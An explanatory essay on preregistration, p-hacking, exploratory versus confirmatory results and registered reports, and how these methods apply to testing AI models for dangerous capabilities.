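# Registered Reports and Deviation Logs in Exploratory Science, and Their Use in AI Capability Testing

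## Preregistration, capability testing and where they conflict

Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and analyses, with a time stamp, before anyone has seen the data. Medicine adopted a form of it for clinical trials around 2000, and psychology followed after about 2011. It lets readers distinguish results that came from a fixed plan from those the researchers found by exploring. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar need, since companies and governments act on their reports. But exploring is a large part of their work. They change instructions, tools and settings in response to what a model does, because its first performance may be a poor guide to what it can do.

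### How an honest study can find something false

After collecting data, a researcher still has to decide whether to collect more, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare and which variables to control for. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called these choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. Often no single choice is right. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and any of those limits is defensible. The problem arises when researchers choose an option after seeing which one gives the result they prefer.

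Significance testing makes the damage easy to calculate. A test yields a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and by convention many fields count a result as significant when p falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. Now suppose that a researcher runs 20 independent tests and that there is nothing to find in any of them. Each test comes out correctly negative with probability 0.95, and all 20 do so with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is

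1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, at least one result will more likely than not be significant. With 200 tests, the chance exceeds 99.9%. A reader who sees only the one significant result out of 20 will think it had a 1-in-20 chance of occurring.

Several analyses of the same data are not independent, so the rate usually climbs more slowly than this formula implies. Simmons and colleagues measured the rate by simulating 15,000 samples of random numbers containing no effect. Each sample started with 20 observations in each of two groups, and they counted how often at least one of the analyses open to the researcher reached p < 0.05.

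| What the researcher leaves open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four at once | 60.7% |

Choosing between measures involves three tests. Three independent tests would have given a false-positive rate of about 14%, so the overlap between these tests does lower the rate. Even so, four ordinary choices together make a false finding more likely than a correct null result.

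The same researchers then ran an experiment with real people. They asked 20 undergraduates to listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and to give their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjusting for father's age, the researchers found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard the instrumental track (p = 0.040). The statistics were legitimate, but the conclusion is impossible because listening to a song can't change a person's age.

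Running many analyses and reporting only the significant results is now called *p-hacking*. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations changed their minds about how serious it was.

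Counting the tests a researcher ran does not fully solve the problem. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, takes up an argument by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who describe analysis as a "garden of forking paths". A researcher may run only one test but choose it because of how the data looked. With different data, she would have chosen another. Nobody can then know how many tests she might have run, or correct for them. This can happen in good faith, because hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were, and researchers can misremember what they set out to test.

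A researcher can also leave the analysis alone and change the question. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, coined that word for "hypothesizing after the results are known", meaning presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come before them. The usual comparison is with a marksman who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the holes. The holes cannot show that he hits what he aims at, because he used them to place the targets. Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, though Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes them.

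### Where preregistration came from and what it fixes

Another reason to put plans on record in medicine was that sponsors and researchers were leaving trials with negative results unpublished, and could decide which outcomes to report after analysing them. This biased the literature that reached doctors, and according to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, the errors carried over into treatment guidelines. A public register lets readers find out about trials that were never published.

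In 1997 the United States passed its first federal law requiring trial registration, and the resulting register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000, according to the site's *History, Policies, and Laws* page. Journals gave the decisive push in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial that began enrolment after 1 July 2005 only if its organisers had registered it by the time the first participant enrolled. A second US law, in 2007, extended registration to more kinds of trial, required summary results for some of them and introduced fines of up to $10,000 a day.

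More clinical trials are now registered on time, but many still are not. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share registered on time rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that put it at 59% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland. The paper itself examines 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without timely registration in an accepted register. Of these, 155 were later published in a journal, and only about a sixth of those openly disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* had asked researchers whose trials were registered late whether they had registered in advance, and 60 of the 72 who replied said incorrectly that they had. Because the sample includes only problem cases, it gives no overall rate of misreporting, but it does suggest that a claim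 of registration is weak evidence until someone has checked the dates.

Psychologists took up preregistration after a crisis of confidence in their field. In 2011 a leading journal published an article by Daryl Bem that claimed experimental evidence that people can sense future events. The exposure of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had invented data over many years, added to the alarm. *False-Positive Psychology*, by Simmons and colleagues, appeared the same year. It asked researchers to report every measure, condition and exclusion, to set a rule for ending data collection before they began and state it in the article, and to collect at least 20 observations per group or justify a smaller number by the cost of collecting more. Its six requirements for researchers did not include registering a plan. By 2018 Simmons and colleagues had become advocates of preregistration, mainly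 because readers can verify it. In December 2015 they had launched AsPredicted, a website that turns the answers to eight questions into a dated one-page plan, and more than 1,000 people completed one in its first year. Nosek and colleagues counted over 7,000 research registrations on another service, the Open Science Framework. Some journals went further and introduced registered reports, for which they review the plan and accept the article in principle before the results exist.

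Preregistration counters p-hacking by putting the planned analysis on record. A researcher whose decision to control for father's age is questioned can point to the line in the plan where she said she would. A plan that names the hypothesis also counters HARKing, since its date shows whether the hypothesis came before the results. Researcher degrees of freedom remain, but the researcher makes these choices before the data can influence her, provided that the plan is specific enough to leave few of them open.

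Preregistration cannot stop a researcher from registering a bad procedure, such as a rule to try one exclusion after another until p falls below 0.05. She can also register 20 studies faithfully, get one positive result and discuss only that one, in which case the 64% calculation applies to whole studies. Public plans make both faults detectable, but AsPredicted lets users keep their plans private permanently. Nosek and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence that preregistration makes findings more reliable was mostly correlational when they wrote. They cite a sample of clinical trials in which the rate of positive results dropped sharply after researchers were required to register their main outcomes.

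Researchers may still explore their data in any way they like after the registered analysis, provided they say which results came from the plan. They usually call a result *confirmatory* if they fixed the test's procedure before seeing the data, and *exploratory* if their later choices shaped it or may have shaped it. Methodologists disagree about whether exploratory results should count for less, and by how much.

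### What a capability evaluation is for

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in some domain. It may be a set of questions with a marking scheme, an open-ended session in which experts probe the model, or a study that measures whether people perform a task better with the model's help than without it. It may also be a task in which the model works as an agent, for example by finding a "flag", a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, concentrates on abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm: helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, or conducting AI research autonomously.

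Developers run many of these tests themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. Test results help the company decide whether to add safeguards, tighten security, test further, or hold back development or release. A developer may argue that a new model is acceptable because it scores below an older one that proved safe enough to release. Or it may argue that the model lacks a skill that an attack would require, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. Both arguments hold only if the model's low scores are accurate.

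Governments also test models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them before and after release. In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now called CAISSI, does this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of its tests, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, on which the company Scale AI has evaluated roughly 30 models. Independent organisations such as METR, which built a suite of research-engineering tasks, also provide evidence. None of this evidence certifies that a model is safe, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when it was still the AI Safety Institute, says the science is too young for that.

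The same document describes testing in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, human experts follow with slower work. This saves effort, but a mistakenly low score in the automated tests can go uncorrected, because nobody may look again after a reassuring result.

*Capability elicitation* is the effort to find out what a model can do by changing its prompts, tools or settings, or by training it further. A determined user would try the same things, so a test that omits them may understate what the model makes possible. UK AISI says it is a long way from being able to claim that its methods reveal the most a model can do.

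### The conflict

Suppose an evaluator registers a test of 100 chemistry questions. Her plan fixes the prompt, which tells the model to put its answer in square brackets, and the scoring program, which reads only the text inside the brackets. The model follows the instruction incorrectly, putting its working in the brackets and the answer underneath, and scores 4 out of 100. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that about 70 of the answers are correct.

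She can reword the prompt and rerun the test, but that breaks her plan, and her figure then comes from a procedure she chose after seeing the data. If she keeps to the plan and reports 4, she tells anyone who relies on her report that the model can do almost no chemistry, which she knows is false.

Laboratory scientists meet milder versions of this problem. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist who registers an experiment on infants and then finds that some of them fall asleep during it, which her plan doesn't cover. Keeping them in the analysis would be silly. Nosek and colleagues advise making the change, reporting it and explaining it, since readers still learn far more from a plan with disclosed changes than from no plan. This advice seems right for the chemistry test too, though incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum likewise asks evaluators to separate easily fixable faults, such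 as poor prompting, from real limits on what a model can do.

But a sleeping baby is an accident that interrupts a study, whereas elicitation consists of changing the set-up in response to the model. After dealing with the brackets, the evaluator may find that the model runs out of space for its answer, then that it does better with a calculator, then that it does better still when it checks its own work. Each change may be as reasonable as the first, but by the end little of the registered procedure may be left. UK AISI's practice shows this conflict. Its staff design, review and approve an evaluation, including a draft of the report, before they get access to the model, which they say amounts to "preregistration". The plan includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tool set-up or settings.

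Researchers in the two fields also worry about different errors. Simmons and colleagues thought false positives were perhaps the most damaging mistake a scientist can make, and preregistration developed largely to guard against them. The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a harmful capability worse than doing some unnecessary testing. An evaluator who refuses to change her prompt guards against an inflated score but is more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

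Evaluators still need plans, because their choices can push a score up or down. A company that hopes for a low score has little reason to read the transcripts when it gets one. A tester who hopes for a striking result can try 40 prompts and report the best, and part of the gain may be luck. Readers who see only the final score cannot tell either case from careful work, so they need a record of what the evaluators planned and what they changed. Evaluators also need permission to change the plan. They could register a core test, run it exactly as written, and then elicit freely, labelling everything after the core as exploratory. This could give readers the protection of a plan, but the exploratory label might lead them to discount a capability that the model really has.

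## Confirmatory and exploratory results

Advocates of preregistration usually give exploratory results less weight than confirmatory ones, based on an argument about error rates. Critics have attacked almost every step of that argument. Part of the dispute arises because people define "exploratory" and "confirmatory" differently.

### What the two words mean

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and four colleagues set out an influential version of the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012). They complained that psychologists hardly ever commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. They placed studies on a continuum from exploratory, where the researcher finds her hypothesis in the data, to confirmatory, where she has written out the whole analysis before testing the first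 participant. Most research is an unknown mix of the two, according to In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm*.

Nosek and colleagues prefer the words *prediction* and *postdiction*. In prediction, a researcher gathers new data to test an idea that could turn out to be wrong, while in postdiction she uses data she already has to work out why something happened. They value postdiction because it helps scientists discover possibilities they had not considered, but they object to mistaking it for prediction, which makes people too confident in an explanation that nobody has tested yet.

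Both accounts tend to merge three questions: whether the hypothesis came before the data, whether the researcher fixed the analysis before seeing the data, and whether she used the same data both to form the hypothesis and to test it. The answers can differ. A researcher who has believed for ten years that coffee harms sleep may still choose part of her analysis, such as which nights to exclude, after looking at the results. Another may have no hypothesis but register a plan to correlate ten personality traits with five health outcomes, with a correction for all 50 tests. A third may form a hypothesis on one half of a data set and test it on the other half, so that her hypothesis comes after the data were collected but is not tested on the observations that suggested it.

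The usual definition is based on when the researcher fixed the procedure, so it answers only the question about the analysis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) describes three other definitions in the literature. Some people call formal procedures such as significance tests confirmatory and informal ones such as graphs exploratory. Some call a test confirmatory only if the researcher registered it. Others reserve the word for procedures whose actual error rates match their stated ones. These definitions conflict, because a researcher can register a test that has the wrong error rate or run a sound test without registering it.

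### Severity

In *Means to valuable exploration*, Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022) distinguish confirmatory from exploratory results using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of *severity*. A test's severity is the probability that it would have shown a claim to be false if the claim were false. A claim gains support by passing a severe test.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 foods for an effect on sleep, using independent tests at the 5% level, and will announce that diet affects sleep if any result is significant. If none of the foods has an effect, she still has about a 64% chance of making this false claim. If she had tested only coffee, and it had no effect, her chance of falsely claiming one would have been 5%. She can truthfully report p < 0.05 after a significant result in either case, but with 20 foods she would probably have found one even if none of them affected sleep.

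Höfler and colleagues count a result as confirming a claim if it meets a standard of evidence, usually p < 0.05, and the data influenced neither the choice of the standard nor how the researcher applied it. In principle, this allows changes of plan. A researcher who switches to another statistical model because her data violate the first model's assumptions, and not because the second gives a smaller p-value, has kept to the standard. But nobody else can inspect her motive, so Höfler and colleagues propose to accept only preregistered analyses as confirmatory until someone finds a better means of control. They admit that some researchers who worked properly will be misjudged.

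Under this proposal, a result may be labelled "exploratory" either because the test lacked severity or because the test was severe but the researcher could not prove it. Readers therefore cannot infer from the label alone that the test lacked severity.

Mayo's severity calculations account for chance but, as Höfler and colleagues point out, not for systematic error, such as participants misunderstanding the instructions. A registered test can therefore be well protected against chance findings and still measure the wrong thing.

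### The argument for discounting

To discount a result is to give it less weight because of how someone found it. The argument for discounting exploratory results goes roughly like this:

1. The error rate of a result depends on how many ways the researcher could have obtained it.
2. Exploration leaves that number unknown.
3. So the error rate of an exploratory result is unknown.
4. So an exploratory result deserves less weight than a confirmatory one.

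Nosek and colleagues call a p-value uninterpretable when it comes from a search guided by the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote in 2012 that researchers cannot present exploratory studies as strong evidence for a claim.

### Which tests count

In the 20-food example, the researcher might find a significant result only for coffee. Rubin (2017) argues that the number of times she tests the same null hypothesis matters, not the number of hypotheses in her study. She tested the claim about coffee once, so if coffee has no effect, she had a 5% chance of a false positive from that test, however many other foods she tested. Rubin concludes that p-values keep their meaning in exploratory work.

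Höfler and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish a local claim, here that coffee affects sleep, from the global claim that some food or other does. The test of the local claim was somewhat severe, because it could easily have come out negative. But they worry that researchers treat evidence for the local claim as evidence for the global one, for instance by using the coffee result to support a general theory of diet and sleep.

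If no food has an effect and the researcher reports only her significant results, every effect she reports will be false. Rubin's 5% error rate is correct for the coffee test, but it is little help to a reader who hears about coffee only because the result was significant. If she reports all 20 tests, the reader can take their number into account. Rubin's argument also doesn't apply to a researcher who analyses the effect of coffee in five different ways and keeps the best result, since those are five tests of one null hypothesis. The premise that error rates depend on the number of routes to a result therefore holds, provided one specifies which claim the result is meant to support.

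### Correcting for a search

Devezer and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid after a researcher has looked at the data. A valid test needs the right reference distribution, which is the spread of results the procedure would give if there were no effect. A researcher can work out this distribution for a procedure that includes looking at the data.

Their example compares the averages of two groups. If the groups do not really differ, the test statistic z follows the standard normal distribution, and it exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05. Now suppose that the researcher looks to see which group came out higher and only then tests whether that group is truly higher. Because she always tests in the direction she has seen, z is never negative, and her chance of a false positive is

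P(z > 1.645 | z > 0) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10.

She has doubled her error rate. If she raises the limit to 1.96, that brings it back down to 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, and the test is valid again, although she took her hypothesis from the data she tested it on.

Devezer and colleagues checked this by simulating a million repetitions. When researchers used the data to choose the direction of a test and adjusted for that choice, the error rate was correct. Without the adjustment, it was twice the correct rate. They also simulated researchers who followed a registered plan exactly, but whose plan wrongly assumed normally distributed data. Those tests also gave too many false positives at some thresholds.

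For harder cases they offer a general method. The researcher simulates many data sets that contain no effect, keeps only those that would have led her to run this particular test, and checks how the test performs on them. She can only do this if she can say which data sets would have led her to run the test.

In *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers argued that it is not clear what a researcher exploring data ought to correct for, because she may have tested any number of hypotheses "by eye" while scrolling through the figures. He also narrowed his claim. He accepts some kinds of data reuse with the proper correction, but rejects testing a hypothesis on the same data that inspired it.

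He also makes the case in Bayesian terms. Bayesian statisticians start with the odds they gave a hypothesis before seeing the data and multiply them by how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than its rival does. If the odds were 1 to 10 and the data favour the hypothesis by a factor of 10, the researcher should end up at even odds. But if she has already raised her starting odds to even because of the data, multiplying by 10 takes her to 10 to 1, and she has counted the same evidence twice. A researcher who thinks of the hypothesis after seeing the data makes no mistake if she gives it the odds it deserved beforehand. Hindsight makes those odds hard to recover, though, and a written plan helps somewhat with that.

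Both sides seem to be right about different kinds of exploration. If a researcher follows a rule that she can write down, such as "test whichever direction I see", she can correct for it. If she browses the data without such a rule, an exact correction isn't possible. A record of everything she tried would make the correction more accurate but still not exact, because it would omit the tests she would have run if the data had looked different.

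### When the number need not be known

Readers can sometimes rule out a search through many analyses as the explanation for a result without knowing exactly how many analyses were possible, because an upper limit on the number is enough. If a researcher could have carried out at most N analyses, and there is no effect to find, then the chance that at least one of them yields a p-value as small as p is at most N × p, even if the analyses overlap. With p = 0.04 and 25 possible analyses, this upper limit is 1, and the result may well be luck. With p = 0.000000001 and 10,000 possible analyses, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000 if the statistical model is sound, so searching does not explain the result.

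Some unplanned observations are so clear that correcting for multiple comparisons would be pointless. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were projecting dots of light onto a screen to find out what cells in the visual cortex respond to, without success. Then one cell responded strongly as they inserted a slide, which had cast a faint, sharp shadow on the retina. Hubel recalled that the cell "went off like a machine gun".

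Yet Hubel also said that they took months to convince themselves that the effect was not an optical artefact. A very large effect rules out luck, but the equipment could still have produced it. Registering the experiment would not have helped them rule that out either.

If the number of analyses is unknown, the exact error rate is unknown too, but it still has an upper limit. That limit may be all the reader needs when the effect is huge, though it is too high to be informative when the effect is modest and the data set is rich.

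### A registered test of a bad measure

The last step of the argument compares exploratory results with confirmatory ones, so it depends on how good the confirmatory ones are. According to Höfler and colleagues, Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a study's quality has no logical connection with whether a researcher registered it. *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests* (Rubin and Donkin, 2022) gives an example in which the unplanned test is plainly better.

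A researcher registers a study of whether men and women differ in self-esteem, using a five-item questionnaire. Her planned check of whether the items agree with one another shows that they don't. The problem is item 4, probably because she made a mistake in its wording, and the other four items agree well enough. She then runs the registered test with all five items and an unplanned test with four, and the results contradict each other. Rubin and Donkin say she should favor the unplanned test. They must be right, because the registered test, though planned in advance, uses a faulty instrument, much like the chemistry test whose scoring program read only the text inside the brackets.

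Her change is acceptable because she dropped item 4 based on how it related to the other items, without looking at the difference between men and women. If she had tried leaving out each item in turn and kept the version with the largest difference, she might have ended up with the same questionnaire, but the result would have deserved far less trust. Preregistration would still have allowed the change. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree, which states in advance what the researcher will do if a check fails, or registering the study in stages. Rubin and Donkin accept that either would have worked here, but reply that real researchers do not foresee everything.

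They also argue more broadly that the problem with a bad exploratory test is circular reasoning, in which the researcher uses a result to build a hypothesis and then cites the same result to support it. A reader can detect this by checking whether the result appears in the reasoning for the hypothesis, without knowing when the researcher thought of it. They describe two ways in which a hypothesis formed after seeing the results can avoid this circularity. The researcher may build it on one result and test it against a different result from the same data, or she may derive it from an existing theory, even if she looked for that theory because of the result.

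Both routes are less safe than they sound. If the sample happens to contain unusually confident men, they will score high on one measure of self-esteem and probably on a second, so the second test repeats much of the same luck. A researcher who searches a large literature for a theory may find one that predicts higher self-esteem in men and another that predicts the reverse. If she would have cited whichever fitted her result, her hypothesis could hardly have failed, and readers could not tell this from the published reasoning. Rubin and Donkin answer that readers will prefer other explanations to a strained or overcomplicated derivation, which will catch some cases. They also cite a study in which 41.7% of hypotheses that researchers had possibly made up after the fact were paired with non-significant results. Late hypotheses evidently can fail, but this does not show that they fail as often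 as they should.

Rubin and Donkin list further advantages of unplanned tests. Publicly committing to a plan may make researchers reluctant to consider other explanations. A correct prediction may impress readers even if it was a lucky guess that the theory did not require. Researchers who can fit a hypothesis to their results have less reason to fake data. Peer reviewers can suggest analyses after seeing the results. The point about reviewers is the easiest to accept. Rubin and Donkin admit that they cannot say how large the effects of commitment and lucky guesses are among scientists. The argument about fraud is weaker than it looks, because researchers who are free to fit a hypothesis to their results can also present noise as a finding.

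They claim only that particular exploratory tests can be more convincing than particular confirmatory ones, and they expressly do not claim that exploratory tests usually are. In a summary of the paper, Rubin (2022) asks researchers to judge results case by case. Wagenmakers would probably object to little of this, since he concedes that people can register poor plans and says he is "all in favor" of statistics in exploratory projects if researchers acknowledge the exploration. The main disagreement is over what readers should assume about a result when they lack the time or information to judge it.

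### How chance discoveries gained their weight

The psychologist Dorothy Bishop wanted to know whether preregistration would have made her field miss any important findings. In *Ten serendipitous findings in psychology* (2016), she collected ten discoveries in which chance reportedly played a part. She strongly supports preregistration and holds that researchers should report an unplanned observation in a separate section, without p-values, and then test it properly.

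One of Bishop's examples is John O'Keefe's discovery of place cells. He recorded from cells in the hippocampus of animals during their normal activities, with no firm idea of what would make the cells fire. After several months he realised that some of them responded to where the animal was, whatever it was doing. He and his colleagues then tested the idea in a series of experiments. Doreen Kimura played different digits to people's two ears at once and found that they reported more of those they heard on the right. Bishop recalls hearing that it took time to rule out unbalanced headphones as the cause. R. Conrad noticed that people who were trying to remember letters confused those that rhyme, such as P and D. When the letters had been spoken aloud, researchers attributed this to mishearing, until further experiments showed that the confusion happened in memory.

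Peter Thompson discovered the Thatcher illusion after inverting the eyes and mouth in a photograph of Margaret Thatcher, which made it hideous. He went to fetch sticky tape, came back to the other side of the table, and found that the picture looked fine upside down. Anyone with the picture can repeat the test in a few seconds. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips say "ga" report hearing "da". The paper that introduced this effect contains no p-values.

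Bishop chose famous successes, and no doubt many more chance observations came to nothing and were forgotten, so her list cannot show how often such observations hold up. It does show that researchers made these ones credible by repeating the observation, looking for mundane causes such as the headphones, and deriving new predictions that could fail. A reader can check these steps without knowing whether the original observation was planned. Devezer and colleagues argue that researchers at the exploratory stage may reasonably care more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm, but that careless statistics will not help them, because a data set contains endless patterns and most of them mean nothing.

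When a result is labeled exploratory, readers have reason to ask how much searching could have produced it and what the researcher had seen when she made her choices. They should discount it heavily if the effect is small, many analyses were possible, and she kept no record. The label alone gives little reason for doubt if the effect is far too large for any plausible search to have produced, or if her choices did not depend on the outcome she was measuring. It does not mean that the result is probably false or that a registered result on the same question is better.

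Labeling a result confirmatory or exploratory affects what a researcher may claim. Höfler and colleagues imagine a treatment that fails its registered test but seems to work among the women in the study. The researcher should not claim to have confirmed that it works in women, but she can propose that it does and then test the treatment in a new group of women.

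## Registered reports and their versions for exploratory research

Preregistration gives readers more information about a study, but it does little to change which studies journals publish. A psychologist may follow her plan exactly, find no effect, and then be unable to publish the article. If she expects this, she has a reason to keep analysing until she finds an effect. A registered report removes that reason, because the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the results.

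In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested judging research by its procedures alone, as Chambers and Tzavella (2022) recount in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*. A parapsychology journal worked this way from 1976 until 1992, but hardly anyone outside its field noticed. The present form dates from 2013, when *Cortex* and two other psychology journals began to offer it. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, 295 journals offered registered reports, and 81 of them had published 483 completed ones.

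### How a registered report works

At stage 1 the authors submit an introduction, their hypotheses, a detailed method and an analysis plan, along with any preliminary data. The reviewers ask whether the research question makes sense, whether another expert could repeat the study from the description, and whether the authors have said which result would lead to which conclusion. Because nobody has collected the study's data yet, the reviewers can help correct problems that they could only point out in a finished article.

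They also look for outcome-neutral checks, which show whether the study can answer its question. Someone studying coffee and sleep might first confirm that her monitor can tell sleep from lying awake. If it can't, she can't conclude anything from finding no difference between coffee drinkers and other people. A similar check could have caught the problem in the chemistry test with the square brackets. If the evaluator had first run the scoring program on correct answers in several layouts, she would have seen it miss some of them.

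Many journals also demand large samples. *Cortex* requires 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as the authors suppose, and sets the significance threshold at 0.02 instead of the usual 0.05. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical routes to preregistration* that registered reports often have samples about ten times as large as those in ordinary articles.

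When the reviewers approve the plan, the editor grants *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret their findings in line with the evidence. The authors register the approved plan, either publicly or under a temporary embargo, and start collecting data. From then on, they may make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

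At stage 2, the authors submit the same introduction and method with the results and a discussion added. The reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. They cannot reconsider whether the study was worth doing. A reviewer may point out a design flaw that everyone missed at stage 1, and the authors will probably have to discuss it, but the editor will rarely reject the article because of it. The editor can reject a study that fails the quality checks named in the plan, but this almost never happens. At the three journals for which Chambers and Tzavella give a figure, where Chambers handled registered reports, editors had rejected none at stage 2.

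Authors may add unplanned analyses under a separate heading. Reviewers can suggest some, but the authors need not run them unless they want to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the registered results. Chambers and Tzavella ask authors to weight their conclusions in favour of the registered analyses. Binney and colleagues are stricter and say that unplanned analyses cannot drive the main conclusions.

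The format therefore marks all unplanned analyses as weaker evidence, without distinguishing between them. A researcher who drops a badly worded questionnaire item must put her corrected result under the same heading as one who tries 20 subgroups and reports the best. Chambers and Tzavella list among their open questions whether the registered findings in these articles replicate more often than the exploratory ones. When they wrote, the rule rested on the argument about error rates, and nobody had established how much less weight unplanned analyses should get.

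### What registered reports have changed

If authors and editors have been hiding failed predictions, registered reports should contain more of them than ordinary articles do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. It looked at the first hypothesis in each article. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

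A little arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and that researchers report every result honestly. The expected share of positive results is then

power × *t* + false-positive rate × (1 − *t*).

Even if every hypothesis were true, this could not exceed the power. With 90% power, which is more than psychologists usually achieved, honest reporting would on average give at most 90% positive results. So good guessing alone is unlikely to explain the ordinary articles. Either studies with negative results went unpublished, or researchers adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until the two agreed. If the registered reports also had 90% power, with a false-positive rate of 5%, then 44% positive results would mean that

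*t* = (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.46,

or that a little under half of their hypotheses were true. That seems a believable figure for people testing ideas whose truth they don't know.

The format's own contribution to the 52-point gap is harder to determine. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports came from replications of earlier studies, and researchers may prefer to replicate findings they doubt. The share of true hypotheses in ordinary articles is unknown, but suppose it was 70%. Honest reporting at 90% power would then have produced about 65% positive results. The choice of hypotheses would account for about 20 points of the gap, and the remaining 30 or so would need another explanation.

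A larger share of negative results also doesn't show that the studies were any good. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and their colleagues tried to measure quality directly. They compared 29 published registered reports with 57 ordinary articles. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics and came from the same journals at about the same time.

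In one study, 353 researchers each rated one registered report and one ordinary article, in random order. They scored each paper on 8 criteria after reading the introduction and method, before seeing any results. They scored it on 7 more after reading the results and discussion, and on another 4 after reading the title and abstract. Registered reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. Their advantage was substantial for the rigour of the method, the rigour of the analysis and overall quality. The difference in novelty was so small that ordinary articles might in fact be slightly more novel, but there was no sign that registration makes research much less novel.

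Chambers and Tzavella describe the articles as only partially blinded, so some raters may have guessed which was which. They add that the results held among raters who had said they were sceptical or neutral about the format, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

The larger problem is that authors choose which studies to submit as registered reports. Errington acknowledged that his team had not assigned studies to the format at random, so it is uncertain whether the format caused the difference. Comparing articles by the same lead authors partly addresses this, because a careful researcher will presumably be careful in both. But she may have registered the study she had planned best, or the one whose method was already well established.

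An audit by Binney and colleagues suggests that this kind of selection can be severe. Nearly half of the 145 ordinary research articles that *Cortex* accepted in 2022 involved people with neurological or similar conditions. Of the 62 registered reports it accepted from 2018 to 2022, only one did. Researchers who study rare patients struggle to reach the required sample sizes. Some also design their tests as they discover what a patient can and cannot do. Evaluators work similarly when they elicit a model's capabilities, and studies of registered reports provide the least evidence about this kind of research.

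Random assignment would settle much of this, and *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposed a randomised trial of the format. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) still described the evidence that registered reports reduce bias as relatively limited. Some of the favourable assessments come from people with a stake in the format. Chambers chairs a committee on registered reports that the Center for Open Science supports, and Errington is the Center's director of research. Their involvement makes independent tests more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss their figures.

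### Studies without a hypothesis

A study can have a fixed plan without a hypothesis. Chambers and Tzavella imagine a marine biologist who wants to measure the fish, plankton and organic matter in an ecosystem to judge its health. She makes no predictions, but she can state in advance how she will collect and analyse her samples and which readings will lead her to call the ecosystem healthy. A registered report would suit her study well, but the format works badly for researchers who do not yet know what they will do after their first result. Editors have tried several ways of accommodating them.

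In 2017 Robert McIntosh, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, introduced a separate article type for exploratory research at *Cortex* with the editorial *Exploratory reports*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Psychology lecturer creates new article format for exploratory research*, he argued that journals sometimes press authors to present open-ended work as if it had confirmed a prediction. Exploratory Reports let authors present such work as open-ended. A month before the launch, in the blog post *Open ended open science* (2017), McIntosh was still asking readers whether the format had a worthwhile role and where its boundaries should lie.

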